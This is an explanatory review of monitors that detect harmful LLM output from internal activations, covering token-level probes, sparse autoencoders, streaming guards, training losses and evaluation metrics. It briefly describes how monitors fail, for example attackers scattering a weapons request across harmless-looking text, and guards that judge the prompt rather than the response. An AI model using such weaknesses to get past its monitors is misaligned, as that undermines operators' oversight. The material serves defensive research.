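# Detecting harmful content across a whole language-model output with token-level probes and sparse features

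## Tokens, activations, probes and sparse features

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models to the public usually add a monitor, or guardrail, which is a separate program that checks for harmful output such as weapons instructions, threats or lies. Conventional monitors read the text itself. A newer kind reads the numbers that the language model computes internally as it writes, and converts them into a harm score at each token. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so this kind of monitor adds almost no computation.

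*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probing to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who fitted small classifiers to a trained network to find out what information each layer held. Other researchers later used this kind of classifier for safety monitoring.

A token-level probe scores each token, but much of what people mean by harm can't be traced to individual tokens. A story can be violent throughout without any one word making it so, and nobody can point to the token that makes an answer misleading. How much this matters depends on what information the activations at each token contain.

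### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how such models work internally, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

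h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

The running total h is the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one token and one layer, and most monitors use activations from this stream. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each of these vectors has 2,304 numbers. A 500-token answer produces 500 such vectors at every layer.

Of the two added terms, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms the vector at each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a "query" vector at the current token and compares it with a "key" vector at each available token. The better the match, the larger the weight that token gets. The weights sum to one, and the head uses them to mix information from the tokens, then adds the result to the residual stream. As *Language Models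 Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, a head at position i reads only from positions j ≤ i, so it can use all earlier text, including the user's prompt, but no later text.

A token-level monitor reads its score at an individual token, but that score can depend on all the text up to that point. For example, the word "knife" starts with the same vector in a recipe and in a murder scene, apart from information about its position. After a few layers of attention, the two activations can differ a great deal because each has taken in information from the text before it. The activation at the last full stop of a 500-token answer can draw on the prompt and all 500 tokens.

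An activation vector can draw on earlier text without containing all of it. The vector has the same length after ten tokens as after ten thousand, and the model was trained to predict the next token, which may not require a summary of the conversation. Researchers therefore have to measure how much information about the earlier text the vector retains. Results can also depend on where in the model the activations are read. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful requests about chemical and biological weapons and got better results from the attention or MLP outputs than from the residual stream.

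### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. The linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the activation x by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

z = w·x + b

A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then maps z to a number between 0 and 1 that one can treat as a probability.

Suppose an activation has three numbers instead of thousands, and training has produced w = (1.5, −0.5, 2) and b = −1. At a token with activation (2, 1, 0), the sum is 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, and the sigmoid gives 0.82. At a token with activation (0, 2, 0), the sum is −2, and the sigmoid gives 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags only the first token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, builds on this formula by joining the activations of all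 layers end to end into one very long x.

The usual explanation for why linear probes work is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so w·x measures how far an activation points in that direction. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, since it may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

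### The sparse autoencoder

Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples of what it is meant to find, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It is a network that learns to represent an activation x as a short list of active features, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands, and to reconstruct the activation from that list. The encoder computes the strength of each feature, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ now stands for a function that sets most strengths to zero. The decoder sums the active features' directions, weighted by strength, and adds a bias to give x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. The difference between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error.

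A toy version has two-number activations, three features and no constants. The features have the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is x = (3, 4.5). Multiplying x by each direction gives strengths of 3 for A, 4.5 for B and 5.4 for C. If the encoder keeps only the strongest feature, C, the decoder returns 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32), which is close to x, with a squared error of 0.09. Keeping A and B instead would rebuild x perfectly, but with two active features. Standard training balances these aims by minimizing the error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. With a penalty rate of 0.1, the total is 0.09 + 0.54 = 0.63 for C alone and 0 + 0.75 = 0.75 for A and B together, so training pushes the encoder toward using C alone.

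Real dictionaries are far larger. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the 2,304 numbers of a Gemma 2 2B activation using about 16,000 features, of which 20 were active at an average token. The features have no names at first, so researchers or a language model collect the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and guess what those texts have in common. A label such as "violent behaviour" is therefore a hypothesis about the feature. A monitor that relies on such a label can also miss relevant text because of feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one has taken over its direction. For example, a "violence" feature might be off during a sword fight because a "sword fight" feature is on.

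A detector built on sparse features is similar to a probe. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, ranks features by how differently they behave on safe and unsafe examples, keeps about 32 of them, and scores each token by a weighted sum of their strengths, which is the same kind of linear formula that a probe can apply to raw activations.

Bhalla and colleagues object that standard SAEs treat tokens as independent and stripped of context. The training objective does handle one activation at a time, but attention has already added context to those activations. Their temporal autoencoders add a training pressure for features to stay active from one token to the next, which standard SAEs lack.

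### Four ways harm can lie in an output

The harmful part of an output can be one short span. For example, a useful email about a dinner reservation might include someone's bank PIN in its fourth line, and the email would be fine without that line.

It can also be a theme, as in a battle scene that is violent throughout and would still be violent if any one sentence were deleted. Bhalla and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sentence on photosynthesis. A feature for "discussion of plant biology" should be active across the whole sentence, while a feature for plural nouns should activate on "plants" and then stop.

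Pieces of text can be harmful together even when each is harmless alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers exploited this by scattering a request across harmless-looking material.

Deception is different again because it depends on how the text relates to what the model represents as true. Suppose an assistant tells a visitor that the museum is open on Mondays. The answer may be deceptive if the model internally represents the museum as closed on Mondays, but it is an honest mistake if the model has the wrong opening hours. The words are the same in both cases, so the text alone can't distinguish them.

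These cases require different things of a monitor. A single high score is enough to catch the PIN, and the battle scene gives the monitor hundreds of chances to catch it. In the party case, the activation at the last clue must contain some information about the earlier clues, which attention allows but does not guarantee. Judging the museum answer requires information that is not in the text.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tried to locate harm word by word. Their labels mark 46.0% of sentences and 32.8% of words as harmful in 12,677 harmful responses to harmful prompts, so more than half of the sentences in these responses pass as harmless. The word-level figure is less informative because a language model judged only whole sentences. A rule then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences and skipped words like "of" and "the", which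 accounts for much of the gap between the two figures. Ant Group's safety team inspected these labels for its *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) and found them noisy. The team explained that harm often arises from how words combine, so an isolated token has no stable label, a problem that extends beyond this dataset. *AERIC* (2026), which proposes a monitor for dialogue, also treats implicit harm as the harder part of the problem.

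### One label per exchange, a decision at every token

Partly for this reason, most training data has only an exchange-level label, which marks a user's prompt and the model's response together as harmful or harmless. Fang and colleagues describe token labels as prohibitively expensive and inherently subjective.

Such a label suits a monitor that runs after the answer is complete. But then either the user has to wait for the check, or the harmful text is already on the screen when the monitor flags it. Streaming detection avoids this by checking the text so far while the model is still generating. A streaming probe must output a probability of harm at every token, but its training data doesn't mark the token where the harm began.

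Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem using two exchanges that share a harmless opening. The one that later turns harmful is labeled 1, and the one that stays harmless is labeled 0. The activations are identical throughout the shared opening, so the probe must give both exchanges the same probability p of being harmful there. In ordinary training, the loss is −log p for the harmful exchange and −log(1 − p) for the harmless one. The total is smallest at p = 0.5, so the probe learns to assign the harmless opening a 50% probability of being harmful.

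For this training set, 0.5 is a correct forecast of how the exchange will end but a wrong judgement of the text so far. Training on exchange-level labels produces the forecast, while an operator deciding whether to interrupt an answer mostly needs the judgement. The forecast will also be inaccurate in real use if training sets contain far more harm than ordinary traffic does. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used about 70,000 prompts, split evenly between harmful and harmless. The remedies mostly change how token scores are weighted or combined during training.

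Researchers can also correct the labels. For its test set, Ant Group's team had a language model judge the first sentence of each response, then the first two, and so on until the text so far was classified as unsafe. This locates where the harm starts without asking whether any single word is harmful. People then checked a core set of 210 examples by hand.

### Measuring a detector

A detector scores texts, and an operator picks the threshold above which a text is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate (the share of harmful texts flagged) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless texts flagged).

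AUROC (the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. If two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) points out that AUROC does not depend on how common the positive cases are, which makes it convenient for comparing studies.

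This convenience can mislead an operator because harmful traffic is rare. If 100 in a million exchanges are harmful, a detector that catches 90 of them at a 1% false-positive rate also flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At a 0.05% false-positive rate, it flags about 500 harmless exchanges, and roughly one flag in seven is correct. The lower rate is close to current practice. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their finished system on Anthropic's real traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

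A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform badly in this region. For example, a detector might rank all biology homework, which makes up 1% of harmless traffic, above every harmful exchange and make no other mistakes. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch even one harmful exchange would also flag all the homework.

Researchers therefore often report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, commonly 1%. The homework detector has a true-positive rate of zero at any false-positive rate below 1%. Measuring at a single point is noisy, because with 1,000 harmless test texts, a false-positive rate of 0.1% depends on one text. Cunningham and colleagues prefer a log-space AUROC, which averages the true-positive rate over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced logarithmically so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1%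 to 10%. The homework detector scores 0.5 on this measure because it fails in the lower half of the range and succeeds in the upper half. A perfect detector scores 1. Random guessing scores about 0.02, as *Scaffold-Aware Generative Augmentation and Reranking for Enhanced Virtual Screening* (2025) calculates for the same measure in drug discovery, so a log-space AUROC of 0.5 is well above chance.

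The choice of metric changes how large an improvement looks. He and colleagues started from a probe with an AUROC of 97.40% and removed 31.2% of the remaining error. This raised the AUROC by less than one point, but the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 35.55%.

False-positive rates measured on different harmless texts are hard to compare, because false positives are much easier to avoid on everyday chat than on professional biology. Also, a probe that is better at ranking whole responses can be worse at locating the harm inside them. When Ant Group's team compared four ways of training a probe on the same model and data, the one with the highest AUROC for whole responses (0.991) had the lowest for individual tokens (0.919).

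### Three views of what a monitor needs

The first view is that token scores suffice if they are trained and combined well, because attention has already brought information from the earlier text to each token. The second, which builds on the argument of Bhalla and colleagues, is that a monitor needs features that stay active across a passage, because ordinary sparse features switch on and off from word to word and miss the theme. The third is that monitoring needs an exchange classifier, a separate language model that reads the response together with its prompt, because some answers look harmless without the question. These views are partly compatible. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on real traffic uses a linear probe to screen everything and an exchange classifier to judge what the probe flags.

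## The case for scoring every token and combining the scores

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) provides the best evidence that token scores can be enough. It describes a linear probe that scores each token as the language model generates it, averages the scores over roughly the last dozen words, and flags the exchange if the average crosses a threshold. No part of the probe takes the whole text as input, so any information it uses about the earlier exchange must have reached the current tokens through the language model's attention.

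### One running score

The probe is linear and takes the concatenated activations of every layer as input. In a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, it has 188,416 weights. For each token, the probe computes a weighted sum z, called the logit, which a sigmoid converts into a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, −4 means about 2% and +4 means about 98%.

During training, the researchers replace each logit with the mean of the last 16:

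z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

Averaging the logits keeps one odd token from causing a whole text to be flagged. Suppose fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and the sixteenth has a logit of +12. The mean is −3, a probability of about 5%, so the text isn't flagged. If all sixteen tokens have a logit of +1, the mean is +1, a probability of about 73%. Steady, moderate evidence therefore raises the score more than one extreme token does.

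Averaging can hide a short harmful span. If the four tokens of a bank PIN have logits of +8 and the twelve tokens before them have logits of −4, the mean is −1, which corresponds to a probability of 27%. A monitor with a threshold of 50% would miss the PIN at that point. It might still catch the PIN a few words later, if the later activations still contain information about it.

In use, the probe replaces the 16-token mean with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into a running total:

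e(t) = a·z(t) + (1 − a)·e(t−1)

Here a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Old tokens never drop out, but their influence shrinks by the same factor at every step. The system only has to store one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. With a = 2/17, a common choice for imitating a 16-token window, the last 16 tokens carry about 86% of the weight. If the logits suddenly change from −4 to +4, this average passes zero at the sixth new token, while the 16-token mean passes it at the ninth.

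Cunningham and colleagues never tried training their probe with the exponential average, so it runs with slightly different smoothing from the kind used in training. Their tests used the exponential average, so the results already include any drop in performance from this mismatch.

### The softmax-weighted loss

Smoothing does not stop exchange-level labels from pushing the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout a shared harmless opening. Cunningham and colleagues fix this by giving each position in the text a weight that depends on its own smoothed logit:

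w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

The sum runs over all positions s, so the weights add up to one. The loss for the exchange is the sum of the ordinary losses at each position, each multiplied by that position's weight. At a low temperature τ, almost all the weight goes to the highest-scoring position, and at a high temperature all positions count about equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

Suppose 99 of a text's 100 positions score −4 and one scores +4. The exponential of 4 is about 54.6. The exponential of −4 is about 0.018, so the 99 low positions add up to about 1.8. The high position therefore gets 54.6/56.4, or about 97%, of the weight. At a temperature of 10, it would get only about 2%.

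The effect on the loss depends on the label:

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.98 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 0.06 | 3.89 |

With equal weights, training penalizes the probe for the 99 low scores in the harmful exchange, even if those 99 positions are harmless. It barely penalizes the false alarm in the harmless exchange, because 99 correct scores dilute it. With softmax weighting, one confident high score is enough to classify a whole exchange as harmful, so training penalizes the false alarm heavily and the low scores in the harmful exchange very little.

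Suppose two exchanges open with the same paragraph on how pesticides protect crops. One continues with instructions for making a nerve agent, and the other with advice on protective gloves. If the probe gives the opening a low score, the opening adds no loss on the harmless exchange. It adds almost none on the harmful exchange either, as long as the later instructions score high, because the opening then has hardly any weight. If the probe gives the opening a high score, the loss on the harmless exchange is large. The combined loss is therefore lowest when the opening scores low and the instructions score high, which is also the correct judgement of the text up to each point.

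The asymmetry suits streaming because a low score early in a harmful answer does little damage if the probe fires when the harm begins, whereas a high score anywhere in a harmless answer stops the answer. Weighting positions by confidence in either direction would not work. In the 100-position example, scores of −4 and +4 indicate equal confidence, so every position would get a weight of 1% and the loss on the harmful exchange would return to 3.98.

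The example is simpler than real training. The formula uses smoothed logits, and a 16-token mean can't jump from −4 to +4 and back in single steps, so a run of neighbouring positions would share the weight. The weights are also nearly equal at the start of training, before the probe has learned to tell positions apart. It learns to tell them apart because pesticide paragraphs appear under both labels, while nerve-agent instructions appear under only one. As the logits on the instructions rise, those positions get more of the weight, and training puts less pressure on the opening.

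Cunningham and colleagues also tried a loss that uses the highest score so far as the prediction for the whole text. This matches a streaming monitor, which cannot take back a flag. But only the highest-scoring position then affects the weights at each training step, which can make training difficult. Another version starts with ordinary predictions and gradually moves to the maximum. Both did worse than softmax weighting with smoothing.

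### How well the probe works

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic chatbot. They used about a quarter of their training exchanges because more data did not improve the probe. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system's safeguards on its owner's behalf. The attackers sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none of their exchanges were used for training.

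A language model graded each completed answer against a list of harmful details. An attack counted as blocked if the monitor flagged it at any point during generation. To compare monitors on equal terms, the researchers set each threshold so that the monitor would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that used all layers, and probes that used fewer layers did worse. The probe did best with both smoothing and softmax weighting, worse with only one of them, and worst with neither. Performance was highest with windows of around 16 tokens and fell with shorter or longer ones.

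More surprisingly, the probe almost matched a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, that was fine-tuned to judge exchanges, and it beat a fine-tuned internal model about a third of that size. Yet a probe with 188,416 weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an external model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe also made different mistakes from the fine-tuned classifiers. Its ranking of the attacks agreed less with either classifier's ranking than those two rankings agreed with each other. Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier blocked more attacks than either did alone, and Anthropic later used this combination in a deployed cascade. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the test data, which usually makes results look better than they are, but equal weights did almost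 as well.

These results are strong evidence that a linear probe can detect attempts to get weapons information, but weaker evidence that one can detect harmful text in general.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did, although all the monitors had the same refusal rate on WildChat. A fair comparison of the monitors for use by chemists would set their thresholds on harmless chemistry requests.

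The scoring rule also ignores timing. A flag on the last word of a harmful answer counts as a block, although by then the user may have read the rest. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may make attacks look less successful than they are. Under the same rule, a probe that fired on the first word of every reply to a dangerous-sounding question would block most of these attacks without detecting anything in the replies. So the 1.4% figure doesn't show whether the probe can find where harm begins.

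Finally, the attacks were fixed in advance. The attackers had not seen this probe's decisions and could not adjust their prompts to avoid it.

### Training on harm marked token by token

Researchers can change the labels instead of the loss. If the training data marks where harm appears, every token has its own correct label and the shared opening is no longer a problem. The three systems below that take this approach are separate language models. They process a response as it arrives and score each token from their own activations, so they need far more compute than a probe on the chatbot.

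Li and colleagues built their streaming content monitor from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained it on FineHarm, their set of 29,000 prompts and responses with the rule-based word labels described earlier. They had first tried two other labelling methods. One marked words to which an uncensored model assigned a much higher probability than a safety-trained model did. The other used GPT-4o-mini to delete words until the text became harmless. They inspected the results by hand and found neither method reliable.

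The monitor has two outputs in training. One scores each token, while the other uses the last token to score the whole response. The researchers add a penalty when the two disagree:

penalty = −log(1 − R + R·M)

R is the probability that the whole response is harmful, and M is the highest probability at any token. If R is 0.9 and M is only 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If M rises to 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.05. This pushes the monitor to give at least one token a high score in any response it scores as harmful. The penalty is zero whenever R is zero, however high a token scores, so the token labels have to prevent false alarms on individual tokens.

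After training, the researchers remove the whole-response output. The monitor then counts harmful tokens and stops the response when the count reaches k, wherever those tokens are. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) from about 0.84 to 0.98, but lowered the true-positive rate from about 0.99 to 0.91. The final systems used k = 4.

The main results use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate, which is low if either of them is low. Macro F1 averages the F1 for harmful responses and the F1 for harmless ones. The table gives it in percent:

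| Model size | Trained and tested on complete responses | Same model applied to growing responses | Streaming content monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The middle column shows how classifiers trained on finished text perform on unfinished text. The largest one wrongly flagged 37% of harmless responses. Training on token labels removed nearly all of this loss in performance. When the researchers trained only on whole-response labels, false alarms became frequent again. They did not test softmax weighting, so the experiment shows that token labels beat a naive use of response labels, but not whether they beat the method of Cunningham and colleagues.

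The monitor also stopped harmful responses early, after 18% of their tokens on average. It caught about half within the first 10% of tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard from Alibaba in two versions, one that reads complete responses and one that scores tokens as they arrive. To label where harm starts in a harmful response for the streaming version, the team cut the response off after each token and had several language models continue it. If the full-response guard classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial, the last token before the cut became a candidate for the point where harm starts.

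That test, which uses continuations to forecast how the response will end, would flag harmless text if used alone, because some models write something harmful after almost any opening of a response to a dangerous question. The team therefore also asked a large language model whether the text so far was already unsafe, without guessing what would follow. They defined the onset, the point where the response turns harmful, as the first token that passed both tests.

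The team then labelled the onset token and every later token as unsafe, including ordinary words like "the". The monitor therefore has to decide whether the text so far has become harmful, rather than whether the current word is harmful, as in FineHarm. Its score should stay high once the text has become harmful. Token-level training can thus teach a lasting signal, although the signal comes from the labels rather than from any pressure on the features.

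The streaming version flags a response only when two tokens in a row look unsafe. On English responses, its average F1 was about two to three points lower than that of the full-response version of the same size, for example 81.8 against 83.7 for the 4-billion-parameter models. That difference is a fair estimate of how much F1 a monitor loses by deciding before the response is complete.

To measure timing, the team asked people to mark the first unsafe sentence in each response. It chose sentences because people often disagreed about individual tokens. The guard's first flag fell within the marked sentence in 86% of 813 responses. The team removed examples on which the annotators were inconsistent, so the 86% describes responses in which people can agree on where the harm starts. Detection was slower in 569 examples that included the written reasoning some models produce before answering,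 where the guard caught about 67% of the harmful texts within 128 tokens.

### Firing before the harm

Stopping a response before anything harmful appears is not necessarily an advantage, because the decision rests on a guess about what comes next. Fang and colleagues asked people to mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses, and found that both Li's monitor and the 8-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard tended to flag responses before that token. The comparison needs independent support, because Fang's team was promoting a competing method and chose responses in which the unsafe part was easy to locate.

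Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe in *HaloGuard 2.0* how their company, Astroware AI, first trained a small streaming guard on 478,532 responses, including 144,721 unsafe ones in which the start of the harmful content was marked. Tokens within 16 positions of a change from safe to unsafe counted five times as much in the loss, so that the guard would learn when to flag a response. But 97.8% of the unsafe responses were harmful from their first token, so the guard could do well in training by judging the prompt and ignoring the response.

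To test for this, the researchers wrote 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard should flag only the harmful one, but it did so in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. On the harmful responses, the median first flag came 40 tokens before the harm started.

The timing of the guard's flags suggests that it was judging the prompt. A flag 40 tokens before the onset cannot have been caused by the harmful text. In a later version of the guard, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response, when its input was almost entirely the prompt. Lenin and colleagues also point out that the guard never flagged the safe response alone, but this is weak evidence because a perfect guard would never do so either.

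This makes the early detection in FineHarm hard to interpret. Of its 12,837 harmful responses, all but 160 answer harmful prompts, while most of its harmless responses answer harmless ones. A monitor that looked only at the prompt would classify 78.5% of the 29,082 examples correctly. Li and colleagues' monitor did much better, so it must also use the response. But we can't tell from the data how many of its early stops depended on the response and how many on the prompt. Li and colleagues also report that the monitor mostly stopped on nouns and verbs, and take this as a sign that it attends to harmful actions and objects. But their labels mark only nouns, verbs and adjectives, so the monitor would show this pattern even if it had learned little more than grammar.

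To fix this, Astroware generated another 106,043 responses in matched pairs. About half of the harmful ones began with safe text, and because the researchers generated the safe and harmful parts separately, they knew exactly where the harm started. They trained a copy of the guard on these responses and averaged its weights with the original's. Average F1 on six English benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, about the same as the best full-response Qwen3Guard. Some of this gain may come from tailoring the training data to the benchmarks, since the researchers used the guard's mistakes on those six test sets to decide what kinds of responses to generate. They did remove copies and near-copies of the test examples.

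Averaging also lost some of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round, the copy trained on matched pairs detected 72.6% of harmful responses in the onset test but had an average F1 of 76.3. The averaged model detected 47.6% and had an F1 of 81.0. An operator who wants to stop harm midway through a response would prefer the first model, even though it would rank lower on a leaderboard.

### Rules for stopping

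Each of these systems needs a rule that turns token scores into a decision, and that rule determines which kinds of harm the system can catch. The guard from Lenin and colleagues fires when one token has a probability of at least 97.5% or two adjacent tokens each have a probability of at least 70%. The table applies this rule and the others to four made-up responses in which all remaining tokens have a probability of 2%. It assumes a threshold of 50% for the 16-token mean of logits.

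| High-scoring tokens | 16-token mean | Four tokens of at least 0.7, anywhere | Two adjacent unsafe tokens | One of at least 0.975 or two adjacent of at least 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 98% | No flag | No flag | No flag | Flag at once |
| Three adjacent at 98% | No flag | No flag | Flag at the second | Flag at the first |
| Four at 80%, far apart | No flag | Flag at the fourth | No flag | No flag |
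| Thirty adjacent at 80% | Flag at the twelfth | Flag at the fourth | Flag at the second | Flag at the second |

Averaging the token scores catches only sustained harm. That works for weapons instructions, which usually run for many sentences, and would work for a violent story, but it works much less well for a leaked password. Lenin and colleagues rejected window averages because they wanted a rule that could catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens, such as a bare "yes" to a question that should not get one. Few benchmark responses are that short, so a guard that misses all of them can still have a high F1. Lenin and colleagues' own multilingual guard needs three high-scoring tokens in a row, so it cannot flag an answer of one or two tokens.

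Counting tokens anywhere in the text is the only rule in the table that adds up scattered evidence. But the count never goes down, so a long harmless response has more chances to reach four. The other rules also get more chances to fire as a text grows, which is a problem for any monitor that makes a decision at every token.

The table holds the token scores fixed, but in practice they depend on training. A probe trained with a 16-token mean learns to produce long runs of high scores, because isolated high scores do not improve its performance in training. Changing the rule for combining scores after training would lose part of what made the probe work.

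### The same probe on different benchmarks

A result on one kind of harm may also be weak evidence about another. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, tested the same type of probe on three datasets. They took the final-layer activation at the last token from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and gave it to a six-layer neural network less than 0.2% of the model's size. This is the simplest way to get one score for a text, because there are no token scores to combine.

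| Dataset | What it contains | Precision | True-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, plain requests only | Prompts | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| BeaverTails | Questions with answers | 84.1% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | Prompts | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.5% |

The probe's F1 is 16 points higher on WildJailbreak than on BeaverTails. Khatri and colleagues left out WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests or make harmless ones look suspicious. The remaining requests were openly harmful or openly harmless, and one activation is enough to separate them almost perfectly. BeaverTails tests whether a probe can judge answers across 14 kinds of harm, which is closer to monitoring an output.

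Khatri and colleagues cite published F1 scores on BeaverTails for two guard models with 7 billion parameters each, 84.4% for WildGuard and 89.9% for BeaverDam. On AEGIS 2.0, the probe's 83.5% is slightly above WildGuard's 81.9%. A probe on a single activation can therefore come close to a separate guard model, though not always to the best one. The probe read only the end of each text, so the experiment does not show how it would behave while a response is being written. The researchers also conclude that a model stores safety information in a form that a linear probe could separate, but their own probe was a nonlinear network and they report no linear probe for comparison.

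Some of the shortfall on the harder datasets comes from the labels. When Astroware's researchers reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of their guard made on benchmarks, they attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences between the benchmark's policy and their own, with some errors in both groups. They had a reason to blame the benchmarks because they were judging their own product, but they still accepted two-thirds of the errors as genuine.

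## The case for features that stay active across a passage

Averaging token scores smooths a detector's output, but Bhalla and colleagues propose changing its inputs. If a feature stayed active for as long as its topic lasted, a monitor could detect a theme such as violence from a few features at any point in the text, instead of combining scores that vary from word to word.

Bhalla and colleagues object that many features in existing sparse autoencoders respond to particular words. One feature in a public autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B has the label "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences", and another public autoencoder has more than 50 features whose descriptions mention the word "the". They think this is probably because the training method misses the meaning that language models represent, rather than because the models represent little beyond surface patterns. Meaning usually changes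 slowly over a text, while grammar changes from word to word. Standard training scores each activation separately, so it doesn't favor a feature that lasts for a paragraph over one that fires on a single word if both reconstruct the activations equally well.

They formalize this by treating each activation as a combination of high-level information h (topic, intent, style) and low-level information l (the current word and its grammar). They assume that h stays roughly constant across a sequence, and that h alone is enough to approximately reconstruct the activation. The first assumption is too strong for many texts, since a story can turn violent in its last paragraph. The training method relies on a weaker version of it, because it only compares neighbouring tokens.

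### How a temporal autoencoder learns

The first 20% of a temporal autoencoder's features form a high-level group, and the other 80% form a low-level group. Training minimizes two reconstruction errors:

L_H = ‖x − x̂_high‖²

L_L = ‖x − x̂_all‖²

The first part of the loss uses only the high-level features, so that group has to reconstruct the activation by itself. The second part uses all the features, so the low-level group learns to fill in what the high-level group leaves out. This two-part loss comes from an earlier design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, so the natural comparison is a Matryoshka autoencoder with the same 20/80 split and no temporal training.

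The new ingredient is a contrastive loss on the high-level features. Each training batch contains N pairs of adjacent tokens from different places in the training text. Let z(t) be the list of high-level feature strengths at token t, and let s be the cosine similarity of two such lists, which is 1 if they contain the same features in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The loss for pair i is

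loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(zᵢ(t), zᵢ(t−1))) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ(t), zⱼ(t−1))) ]

The numerator compares a token with its own predecessor, and the denominator sums that comparison over every predecessor in the batch. The loss is therefore low when a token's features resemble those of the token before it and differ from those of unrelated tokens, which serve as the negatives. A matching term compares each predecessor with all the current tokens. The loss does not apply to the low-level features, so they can change freely from one token to the next.

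Without negatives, a feature that never changes would satisfy the loss perfectly. Suppose a batch has two pairs, one from a recipe and one from a murder trial. If the same features are always on at the same strength, every similarity is 1, the fraction is e/(e + e) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the features change so quickly that neighbouring tokens share none, every similarity is 0 and the loss is again 0.69. If the recipe has one stable set of features and the trial has another, the fraction is e/(e + 1) = 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss therefore favours features that are stable within a text and different between texts.

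### What the temporal features contain

Bhalla and colleagues trained temporal autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia-160m, a research model with 160 million parameters. To find out what the features represent, they trained small classifiers on 1 to 20 features, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The classifiers predicted the question's subject (to test for meaning), which question a token came from (context) and the token's part of speech (syntax).

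The temporal features did clearly better than standard and Matryoshka features on subject and context, and lost little or nothing on syntax. The pattern was the same on Wikipedia and a collection of web pages. This is good evidence that the method gathers information about the topic into fewer features. But a harm monitor has to detect more than the topic, because a lesson on how nerve agents affect the body and instructions for making them are both about nerve agents.

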